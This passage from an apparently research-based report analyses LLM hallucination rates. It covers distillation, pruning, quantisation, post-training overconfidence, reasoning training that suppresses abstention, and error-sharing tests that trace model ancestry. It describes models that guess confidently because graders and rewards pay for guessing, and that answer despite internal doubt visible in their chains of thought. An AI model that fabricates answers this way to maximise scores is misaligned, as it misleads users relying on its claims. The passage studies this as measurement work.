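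*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* also points out that the training data, the rewards and the optimisation all change together between these models. For example, the four models with the full recipe may have improved because their developers had better data. Twelve pairs are too few to separate these causes.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports a similar result on three other tests. Models fine-tuned on R1's reasoning hallucinated far more than models without such training, as did models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions and HalluQA is a similar test in Chinese, but in HaluEval the model judges whether a given answer contains a hallucination. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong judgments, so a model can score badly without inventing anything. In a sample of 200 HaluEval cases, most errors came from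 faulty reasoning steps.

These studies and Li's results on the distilled Llama model don't necessarily conflict. That model is the largest of DeepSeek's six, and a smaller student may forget more when it trains on hundreds of thousands of long responses. The results suggest that distilling reasoning into a student model often reduces its factual recall somewhat and rarely improves it. It is still unclear whether distillation makes models guess more.

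### Small Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models

Alibaba put its two largest first-generation Qwen3 models, with 235 billion and 32 billion parameters, through the full post-training process and distilled the smaller ones from them. Google used distillation to train every Gemma 3 model. In the earlier Gemma 2 family, it used distillation for the 2-billion-parameter model but not the 27-billion-parameter one.

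Most of these models have no undistilled counterpart, so the best available check is Li's line relating model size to accuracy. If distillation damaged recall, distilled models should fall below the line more often than other models.

| Model | Distilled | Accuracy | Expected for its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | No | 55% | 62% |
| Qwen3 32B | No | 47% | 48% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Yes | 45% | 48% |
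| Qwen3 14B | Yes | 44% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | Yes | 42% | 39% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Yes | 11% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 27B | No | 43% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | 32% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 47% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 40% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Yes | 33% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Yes | 20% | 24% |

Most of the distilled models are within about three points of the line, and the undistilled ones do no better. The clear exception is Qwen3 0.6B, the only Qwen3 model here that Li ran without reasoning. This check is coarse because the line is based partly on many of these same models and on others whose developers may also have used distillation. It could miss a penalty of two or three points, but probably not one of ten.

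Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B are the closest to a matched pair. They have the same developer and size, but only Gemma 3 27B is distilled. It scored about four points higher. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the three rarest tiers, where it guesses on almost every question it can't answer reliably and gets some right by luck. The two models are almost equal on the four easier tiers. Google also made many other changes between the two generations.

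Comparing these models with their teachers is harder. Qwen3 14B is three points behind Qwen3 32B and 11 points behind Qwen3 235B. Both gaps are roughly half what Li's line predicts for models of those sizes. Google hasn't named Gemma 3's teacher, so outsiders can't tell how much of the teacher's knowledge or caution the students kept.

Gemma 3 models guess readily, which fits Schulman's prediction. But Meta also used distillation for Llama 3.2 1B, which declined nearly all the rare questions, while Gemma 3 1B guessed on nearly all of them. Distillation therefore can't be what decides how much a small model guesses.

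Kang and colleagues found that models copy the pattern of responses in their training data, which may explain why Llama 3.2 1B is more cautious than Gemma. One of the Llama model's teachers, Llama 3.1 70B, is also cautious, and Gemma's teacher may have been much bolder. However, Meta distilled the model during pretraining and trained it on example answers afterwards, so its caution could just as well come from that later stage.

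### "Mini", "Flash" and "Haiku"

Vendors rarely disclose whether a model sold as "mini", "Flash" or "Haiku" is distilled. They usually don't publish its size either, or how its training data and post-training differed from the larger model's. Any of these differences could cause a gap in hallucination rates between two commercial tiers, so such a gap is weak evidence about distillation.

GPT-4.1 nano has a conditional hallucination rate of about 76% on Li's three rarest tiers, while GPT-5 nano has a rate of about 5%. If OpenAI distilled both models, distillation can produce either a high or a low rate. If it distilled only one, the difference might be important evidence. Readers can't conclude anything about distillation from this pair without knowing which of the models OpenAI distilled.

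Google is a partial exception because it has said that it used distillation for the Gemini 2.5 models of Flash size and smaller. Li's results for two of these models, on the three rarest tiers with reasoning turned on, work out as follows.

| Model | Accuracy | Error share | Conditional hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 45% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 48% | 78% |

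Flash, the distilled model, answers far fewer questions correctly than Pro, but it also declines more often, so it gives only about three more wrong answers per 100 questions. If Pro was Flash's teacher, Schulman's argument would suggest the opposite, that Flash would decline less often than Pro. But Google hasn't said that Pro was the teacher, and Flash had its own post-training.

### Tracing ancestry through shared mistakes

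When a vendor doesn't say how it made a model, the model's mistakes may offer a clue. Independently trained models often get the same facts right because those facts appear in everyone's training data. They are much less likely to give the same wrong founding year for an obscure town. If two models often make the same errors of this kind, one may be derived from the other or trained on its output.

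Li turned this idea into a test using the 400 questions in the fifth and sixth tiers. For each pair of models, the test takes the questions that both answered wrongly, leaving out any that either declined, and calculates

similarity = identical wrong answers / questions both answered wrongly.

Li interprets the results using two thresholds:

- At 0.30 or above, if the models also know largely the same rare facts, they probably share the same weights.
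- From 0.10 to 0.30, one model may be a further-trained or distilled version of the other, or both may have a common ancestor.
- Below 0.10, with at least ten shared errors, they look like separate training runs.

These thresholds are empirical. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which Li treats as the same weights with different settings, have a similarity of 0.56. Pairs of models from different vendors have a median similarity of zero and a mean of 0.02.

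The middle range covers both distillation and ordinary further training, so the test alone can't identify distillation. It could also miss some distilled models. Tang and Yang found that on-policy distillation with reverse KL passes on few facts, so a student trained this way may not learn its teacher's false claims either.

The samples are also very small. The pairs of successive versions that Li discusses shared only 7 to 71 errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 shared 15 errors and gave the same wrong answer in about two of them, for a similarity of 0.13. That puts them in the middle category, but a 95% confidence interval for two out of 15 runs from about 2% to 40%, which covers all three categories.

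Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different vendors. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 has similarities of 0.36 to 0.50 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B, a Mistral model and Qwen-Max, which Li takes as a sign that Baidu trained it on output from several models. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 gave the same wrong answer to about eight of the 21 questions they both got wrong. But among so many pairs, a few will look closely related by chance, and Li says the GPT-5 and Grok 4 result isn't strong enough to rule out an innocent explanation.

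Errors in the answer key are one such explanation. Li's questions originally gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, following Wikidata, and Li corrected it to 2017 after an audit. Before the correction, two unrelated models that both correctly answered 2017 would have appeared to share a mistake. Li fixed the errors the audit found, but in a sample of 15 or 20 questions, one or two missed errors could move a pair of models into a different category. Two models could also share a mistake because both were trained on the same web page that contained it.

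High similarity is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a pair of models, but it can't settle whether a particular "mini" model is distilled. Li cites another detection method, by Qin Shi and colleagues, but it requires the student's weights, which vendors of closed models don't release.

### Pruning

After removing weights or whole layers, developers usually train the pruned model further to recover lost performance, often with the original model as the teacher. Released pruned models therefore tend to be distilled as well, and their test results reflect the combined effect of pruning and distillation.

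Li tested four models that were each made from a larger one. Meta pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make the 1-billion and 3-billion versions of Llama 3.2. Nvidia made Nemotron Super 49B from Llama 3.3 70B, and Nemotron Nano 9B v2 from a 12-billion-parameter model of its own.

| Pruned model | Original model | Accuracy | Expected for its size | Accuracy of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 26% | 39% |
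| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 32% | 39% |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | 34% | 39% | Not tested |
| Nemotron Super 49B | Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 51% | 57% |

Meta's models recall about as much as ordinary models of their size. Nvidia's models recall about five points less, which is what Li's line predicts for a model half as large. Nemotron Super has about 30% fewer parameters than Llama 3.3, which should lower its accuracy by two to three points, but it scores nearly 11 points lower.

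Nemotron Super's losses are mostly among rarer facts. It and Llama 3.3 both answer almost every question in the two easiest tiers, so a buyer who tried a few well-known facts would see no difference between them. In the third tier, accuracy is 84% for Llama 3.3 and 69% for Nemotron Super. In the fourth, it is 71% and 36%.

Meta's models may have done better because Meta trained them more after pruning. It trained its small models on up to 9 trillion tokens, far more than Nvidia used to retrain its pruned 49-billion-parameter model, so Meta's models had more chances to relearn facts. Part of Nvidia's shortfall could also come from post-training that made its models decline to answer more often, since accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has lost a fact or is withholding it.

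Pruning doesn't have to make a model more likely to guess, as Llama 3.2 1B's tendency to decline rare questions shows. But in Roig's tests with documents, it made up answers to 47% of questions about information the documents didn't contain, compared with 40% for Llama 3.1 8B. That difference is modest for a model with less than a sixth of the parameters, and Meta's training after pruning could account for some of it.

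Older research suggested that pruning might even improve faithfulness. In 2024, George Chrysostomou and colleagues pruned five language models and had them summarise documents from five collections. The pruned models generally hallucinated less than the originals, and their summaries shared more wording with the source. This is likely because a model that has lost some of its stored knowledge relies more on the source, which fits the earlier example of a model whose own knowledge led it to contradict its document. The models tested are now several generations old, and a summary that copies more may be more faithful but less useful.

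### Quantisation

Quantisation keeps all of a model's weights but rounds each one to a value from a smaller set. Developers usually train models with 16 bits per weight, and at that precision a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 35 gigabytes and can run on much cheaper hardware.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested how quantisation affects recall of invented facts. They filled small models close to the limit of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, then rounded the weights. Rounding to 8 bits caused essentially no loss, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity by roughly two-thirds, to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

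Commercial models may lose less at 4 bits, because they aren't necessarily so full of facts and because developers can prepare a model for the lower precision. OpenAI, for example, trained its gpt-oss models to work with most of their weights stored at about 4 bits. On Li's questions, each of the two models scored within about two points of the score predicted from its size. Rounding a finished model to 4 bits, as many users do at home, is closer to what Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested.

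Quantisation's effect on guessing is harder to measure. The gpt-oss models often guessed on rare questions, but no 16-bit version has had the same training, so nobody can tell whether quantisation caused this. It could plausibly increase guessing, because a model may guess instead of declining when a name seems vaguely familiar, and rounding could degrade a stored date while leaving the name familiar. Testing this would require running the same model with and without quantisation and counting wrong and declined answers separately.

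Faithfulness could be tested the same way, by having the model summarise the same documents at each precision. Chrysostomou and colleagues' finding about pruning may not apply to quantisation, because rounding changes every weight a little, including those the model uses to copy from its source.

Quantisation adds to the disclosure problem because the company hosting a model may apply it without saying so. Li cites a 2025 study by Irena Gao and colleagues, who tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Quantisation could explain the differences, but so could other changes to the software or the model. Two people who test "the same" Llama model through different hosts could therefore measure different hallucination rates without knowing why.

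## How much can post-training change when model size stays the same?

Post-training can change how often a model guesses by tens of percentage points without changing its size. In October 2026, DeepSeek replaced the weights of V4.1 Flash but kept its architecture, and its conditional hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 96.5% to 66.8%. The rate fell further between two of OpenAI's mid-priced Terra models, from 89.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 34.5% for GPT-6.1 Terra. That is weaker evidence about post-training, because the newer Terra may also have a new base model (the model that pretraining produces).

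### Why guessing pays on most tests

A test that gives no points for a wrong answer or an "I don't know" rewards any guess that might be right. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but its rubric may give more to a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question. It would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected score from giving it is

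q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when q is greater than t. This is the penalty k from the first section, rewritten so that the tester picks a confidence level and the penalty follows from it.

With t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 point. A model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 points, so it should answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 points. The same model now expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points, so it should decline. (For t = 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

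Most earlier hallucination tests that penalised wrong answers didn't mention the penalty in the question. When the penalty is hidden, a bold model scores higher if the penalty is small, and a cautious one scores higher if it is large. If the question states the penalty, one model could in principle score best at every level. Testers could also raise the stated penalty and check whether the model gives fewer wrong answers, which would show whether it can adjust its caution on request.

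Artificial Analysis (2025) also blames tests that don't penalize wrong answers for encouraging guesses. It says the problem is clearest for factual questions, because in programming an attempt that might fail can still be useful.

The arithmetic is sound, but it only shows what a model should do to maximise its score. It doesn't show that developers' training rewards resemble the benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Every vendor faces much the same benchmarks, yet conditional rates on AA-Omniscience range from under 5% to over 95%. The incentive is therefore a decent explanation of why guessing is so common, but explaining the differences between vendors would also require knowing how much each vendor lets these benchmarks shape its training.

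### A floor on the base model's errors

The other half of the theory concerns pretraining. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala made the original argument using an idea from Alan Turing about things nobody has seen yet. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to meet many new ones. Likewise, if many people's birthdays appear only once in the training text, many other people's probably don't appear at all. A base model that imitates the text will state birthdays for those people too, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

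The 2025 version of the proof also covers questions and "I don't know" responses. It says that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. With birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and N is a billion, the middle two terms take off about half a point each, so a perfectly calibrated base model has an error rate of at least 19%. With only a million examples, those terms take off about 12 points and the floor drops to about 8%.

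*Innovation* (2026) objects that the error term in the 2023 proof grows with the number of training documents and eventually makes its lower bound uninformative, unless one adds an assumption about how regularly probability is spread over the possible facts. Without that assumption, a reader might hope to get below the bound by collecting more text.

The 2025 proof also assumes that the right answer is equally likely to be any of the options. Birthdays come close to this, but a model can guess many other facts from clues. For example, a model that has never read about a particular Norwegian politician can still guess the person's nationality from the name. The floor should be lower for facts like these.

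The most important limit is δ, the miscalibration term. A model that never makes errors has to be miscalibrated in this sense, but developers are free to build one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that never hallucinates because it uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Post-training can make a model less calibrated. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

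Two releases built on the same base model also have the same lower limit on their hallucination rate. If one hallucinates much less than the other, the difference must come from what the developer did after pretraining.

### From one version to the next

Vendors update their models often, so there are many before-and-after comparisons. How useful a comparison is depends on whether the base model stayed the same. The table lists the strongest evidence first.

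| Change | Conditional hallucination rate | Sign that the base model stayed the same | Strength as evidence about post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April to July 2026 | 96% → 84% | Same size and architecture, and DeepSeek credits new fine-tuning | Good |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September to October 2026 | 96.5% → 66.8% | Same architecture, new weights | Fairly good |
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% → 50% | Nearly the same accuracy, same knowledge cutoff | Moderate |
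| o4-mini → gpt-5-thinking-mini | 99% → 33% | Similar accuracy | Weak |
| GPT-5.6 Terra → GPT-6.1 Terra | 89.4% → 34.5% | Same product name | Very weak |

(The o4-mini comparison uses SimpleQA and the others use AA-Omniscience.)

The new version of DeepSeek V4 Flash has the same 284 billion parameters as the previous one, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its accuracy stayed at 37%. Its error share, calculated with the identity from the first section, fell from about 60% to about 53%. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, DeepSeek attributed the new version's better performance largely to another round of fine-tuning but didn't explain how this round differed from the previous one.

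DeepSeek says it built V4 Flash by first training more than ten specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, using example answers and then reinforcement learning. It then merged them into one model by on-policy distillation. If it used the same method for the July update, the unchanged accuracy would be expected, since Tang and Yang found that this kind of distillation passes on skills much better than facts.

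The update also raised the model's score on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index from 40 to 50, a large jump for a model of fixed size, but its conditional rate was still 84%. Post-training can therefore make a model much more capable without removing most of its guessing.

The V4.1 Flash update had a bigger effect on guessing. If accuracy stayed the same, the updated model would give about 31% fewer wrong answers. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model, the October build has the same architecture, configuration and tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) as the September one, and only the weights differ. The builds came out 38 days apart, so a complete new pretraining run is unlikely, though DeepSeek could have done some further pretraining as well as post-training.

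Comparing V4 Flash with V4.1 Flash would be much less informative about post-training. DeepSeek describes V4.1 Flash as having a new architecture, new pretraining methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning, so any of the three could account for a difference in hallucination rates.

One update to Google's Pro models mostly increased what the model knew, and the next mostly reduced how often it guessed. Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 53% at launch, the highest of the 40 models tested, but its conditional rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

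Artificial Analysis put the two models' accuracy at 56% and 55% in early 2026. The error share therefore fell from about 39% to about 22%, almost entirely because the newer model declined more often or gave partial answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a 17-point rise in net score and attributed it to fewer wrong guesses.

The two Gemini models plausibly share a base. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* announcement describes the newer model as building on the Gemini 3 series, and both models' training data has a January 2025 cutoff. But *Gemini Takes the Lead* lists the parameter count, architecture details and training methods as undisclosed. Google did say it used reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. None of this explains why the newer model is so much more willing to decline to answer.

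OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison is useful because it reports right answers, wrong answers and declined questions. Per 100 questions, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and declined 1. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and declined 52. The older model attempted about 51 more questions but got only 2 more right. If both models had learned the same facts, those extra guesses were right about 4% of the time.

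Those 2 points put o4-mini ahead on accuracy, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. The comparison is weak evidence about post-training, though, because the two models belong to different generations and, despite their similar accuracy, may not have the same base or even the same size.

The two Terra models have even less documented in common. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Terra as the "capable lower-cost option" next to the flagship Sol and the cheaper Luna, so the name marks a place in the product range, and OpenAI could reuse it for a completely different model. The high starting point is at least credible, since Artificial Analysis had measured GPT-5.6 Terra at 85% in July on the older question set. A customer who upgraded would notice a very large change in behaviour, whatever caused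 it.

Hallucination rates fell in all five comparisons, but a new version can also guess more, as GPT-5.5 did on Li's rarest questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had gained knowledge but had a higher hallucination rate when it was released in April. Developers' priorities seem to matter more than any steady trend towards caution.

### Experiments on a fixed base model

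Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about base models by post-training an open model themselves. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" lowered the conditional rate from 100% to about 35%. That is a bigger change than in the Gemini or DeepSeek updates, and only the answers to some training examples differed.

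Some post-training recipes have less effect. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) fine-tuned search agents on data in which up to 30% of the examples showed refusals, but the agents declined only 11–13% of questions.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked at the opposite danger, that post-training makes a model more confident in its mistakes. They compared five open base models with the developers' post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens was at least 95%.

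The last column of the table is calculated from their counts. In a well-calibrated model, no more than about 5% of these very confident answers should be wrong.

| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | Confident errors, base → post-trained | Share of very confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
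| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training, but they had been so rare that they still made up at most about a sixth of any model's errors. The last column is more worrying. A program that accepts any answer above 95% confidence would have been fairly safe with the base models, but with two of the post-trained models it would accept a wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

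The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues' grading had no separate category for declined questions, so an "I don't know" counted as wrong. Some of the 8 to 11 points the models lost could come from declining more questions.

Another weakness is that their confidence measure averages over tokens. An answer of four tokens at 95% each would pass the threshold, although the whole answer's probability is only about 81%. If the post-trained models wrote longer answers, the predictable words in them could also raise the average.

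Huang and colleagues tested whether the chat format caused the overconfidence. They gave three of the post-trained models the same prompts as the base models, without the special markers that developers put around a user's message. Confident errors fell but remained well above the base models' level.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, bare prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
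| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues' counts suggest that the new weights alone multiply confident errors by 4 to 14, and that adding the chat format then roughly doubles the number or more. They conclude that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their counts don't really support this. For Llama, 529 of the 619 extra confident errors (about 85%) appear only when the chat format is added. The format accounts for about two-thirds of the increase for Qwen and half for Mistral. The exact multiples are not very reliable, because the counts differ from those in the main comparison, where Qwen3 8B made 1,768 confident errors instead of 924.

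They also followed one Llama 3.1 8B base model through successive stages of post-training. Fine-tuning on example answers concentrated the model's probability on fewer tokens. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, then widened the gap between the most likely token and the alternatives. When the most likely token was wrong, the model assigned nearly all its probability to a false answer.

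To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues changed the training method. Standard direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps pushing the preferred response further ahead of the rejected one, even if the model has no knowledge to support it. Their version limits that lead. On Mistral 7B, the limit removed up to 850 confident errors (35%) without lowering scores on the reasoning tests they ran. Because the base model stayed fixed while the training objective changed, this result is better evidence of cause than a comparison of two commercial versions. The benefit appeared when training made several passes through the data, and the limit would do little in a short run.

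Overconfidence also makes hallucinations harder to catch. One common check is to ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, the post-trained models repeated the same false name 68% of the time. A more refined version of the check separated right from wrong answers fairly well for base models, with a score of 0.78 where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.51 for post-trained models.

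Training can also reinforce a model's own mistakes. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tracked models through a training run and compared them before and after the training reinforced a false answer they had produced. Afterwards, the models chose "None of the above" less often in multiple-choice questions about the same facts, and they generally kept recalling the false answer as training continued. Developers often use a penalty during reinforcement learning to limit how far a model drifts from the original, but this barely weakened the effect.

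A reward model or human rater could easily rate a fluent response higher without detecting an invented date in it. Training would then reinforce the date along with the style. Developers who grade responses more carefully would get a more reliable model from the same base.

Post-training can change how much a model appears to know. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that in 16–47% of post-trained models' hallucinations, the model gave the correct answer substantial probability but produced a wrong one. The share rose with model size, and the paper traces the problem to instruction tuning, which concentrates probability on fewer responses. A developer could therefore raise or lower accuracy by a few points without adding or removing facts. The one-point fall between the two Gemini models is well within what such a change could produce, so it is weak evidence that the newer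 model lost knowledge.

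## Does longer reasoning raise or lower hallucination?

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that hallucinated more than their predecessor, o1. (A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers.) On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of public facts about people, the hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini, according to the new models' system card (OpenAI, 2025).

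Evidence suggests that the training behind reasoning models often discourages them from declining to answer, and that the amount of thinking has a smaller and less consistent effect on hallucination. Before this evidence appeared, many readers had concluded that thinking itself makes models hallucinate. More thinking can also produce more correct answers, so the error share and accuracy have to be read together.

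### What the PersonQA scores show

OpenAI didn't say exactly what denominator it used for the hallucination rate. But accuracy and the hallucination rate add up to less than 100% for each model, so both are probably shares of all questions. If so, the model declined or only partly answered the remaining questions, and the conditional rate can be calculated from these two figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Error share | Neither | Conditional hallucination rate |
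|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

According to OpenAI, o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The table is consistent with this, since o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than o1 per 100 questions. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models know less. The table is consistent with that too, because o4-mini's conditional rate is slightly below o3's, and its extra errors come from not knowing the answer to more questions. OpenAI said it needed more research to understand why o3 answers so much more readily than o1.

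The change was smaller on SimpleQA, where the error share rose from 44% for o1 to 51% for o3 and accuracy rose from 47% to 49%. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had shared few details of PersonQA and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. The popular conclusion also has a more basic problem, because o1 and o3 are both reasoning models and comparing them can't show what reasoning does.

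Hallucination rates didn't keep rising in later OpenAI models. GPT-5-thinking-mini, also a reasoning model, made about a third as many errors on SimpleQA as o4-mini. On the older AA-Omniscience questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a conditional rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Astra's accuracy was also four points higher. OpenAI's models therefore still tended to guess well into 2026, but OpenAI reduced the guessing without giving up reasoning.

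### Why rewards for right answers discourage declining

Developers usually train reasoning on problems that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers. A right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0.

Suppose a model tries a hard problem 100 times. It gets 5 attempts right and 60 wrong, and says it doesn't know in the other 35. The average reward is 0.05. Training makes responses that score above the average more likely and the rest less likely, so the model learns to decline less often, even though declining was the sensible response to a problem it could rarely solve. This reward sets the confidence threshold from the previous section to zero.

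Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect on four small Qwen and Llama models. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions. In one, somebody erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers, and the model must find it from the average of the rest. The original problem says the list begins with 1. Without that detail, many answers fit, but a model with ordinary reasoning training assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

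Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training. Song and colleagues report that refusal rates could fall by more than 80%, though none of the models was very good at declining to begin with.

As a remedy, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave the model one point for declining those. The three larger models then declined 79–85% of the same word problems. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, declined only 4% and needed a much larger share of unanswerable problems before it learned to decline them. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, but it fell by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition questions.

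The new reward also changes what a model should do with answerable problems that are too hard for it. If 10% of problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, declining earns 0.1 points on average. If the model has a chance q of being right when a problem is answerable, answering earns 0.9 × q on average, so declining is better when q is below about 11%. Without unanswerable problems, declining is never better than answering.

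Song and colleagues also found that the training carried over to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. One model declined 9% of these before the training and 99% after it. But all five of their tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline almost any factual question would have scored just as well.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

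*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of questions, from 20 datasets. For example, a model should abstain if a user says a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, but doesn't give its weight. Asking for the weight or pointing out that it's missing counts as abstaining.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama and s1.1, which was made from Qwen 2.5 32B, were compared with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, where s1.1's accuracy had improved. When a question lacked necessary information, they often made it up.

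Reinforcement learning can't have caused this drop directly, because both reasoning models were trained only on worked examples. They may have copied the habit from a teacher model that was trained with reinforcement learning. Kirichenko and colleagues have more direct evidence from Tülu 3, an open series whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on examples and then on preferences improved abstention for most kinds of question, but the last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, reduced it.

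The failure seems to come late in the process. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the chains of thought often contained doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway. One would expect this from a reward that depends only on the final answer.

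Follow-ups in 2026 distinguish the effect of reasoning training from the effect of longer reasoning. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on invented terms and entities, and reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones. They did better when asked directly whether the thing existed, but much worse when asked for its meaning, date or place. A larger reasoning budget didn't raise the hallucination rate, and gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low, although its results are harder to interpret because it often hit the token limit before finishing at medium and high effort. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that developers can undo some of the harm from reasoning training by changing the reward again.

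### The same model at different effort

Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they think before answering. Comparing the same model at different settings holds the weights fixed, so differences in pretraining or post-training can't explain a difference in hallucination rate.

Kirichenko and colleagues varied how long s1.1 could think, with limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More thinking raised accuracy, but it made no difference to abstention on one set of unanswerable problems and made abstention worse on another. Results for o1's effort setting were mixed.

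Unanswerable problems are only a partial guide to factual hallucination, because no amount of knowledge would help with them. AA-Omniscience consists of questions that have answers, which the model may or may not have stored. The table shows Artificial Analysis' results on the current version, with error shares and net scores calculated from those results.

| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Error share | Net score |
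|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 48.9% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 47 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 58.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | ≈61% | 42.5% | ≈16.5% | ≈45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 61.6% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 42 |

High effort more than doubles Carbon's hallucinations, from 2.1% of questions (0.511 × 0.042) to 4.8% (0.417 × 0.114). But per 100 questions, Carbon gives 9.4 more right answers at high effort and only 2.6 more wrong ones, so about 78% of its extra answers are right. High effort is better unless a wrong answer does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as a right one does good.

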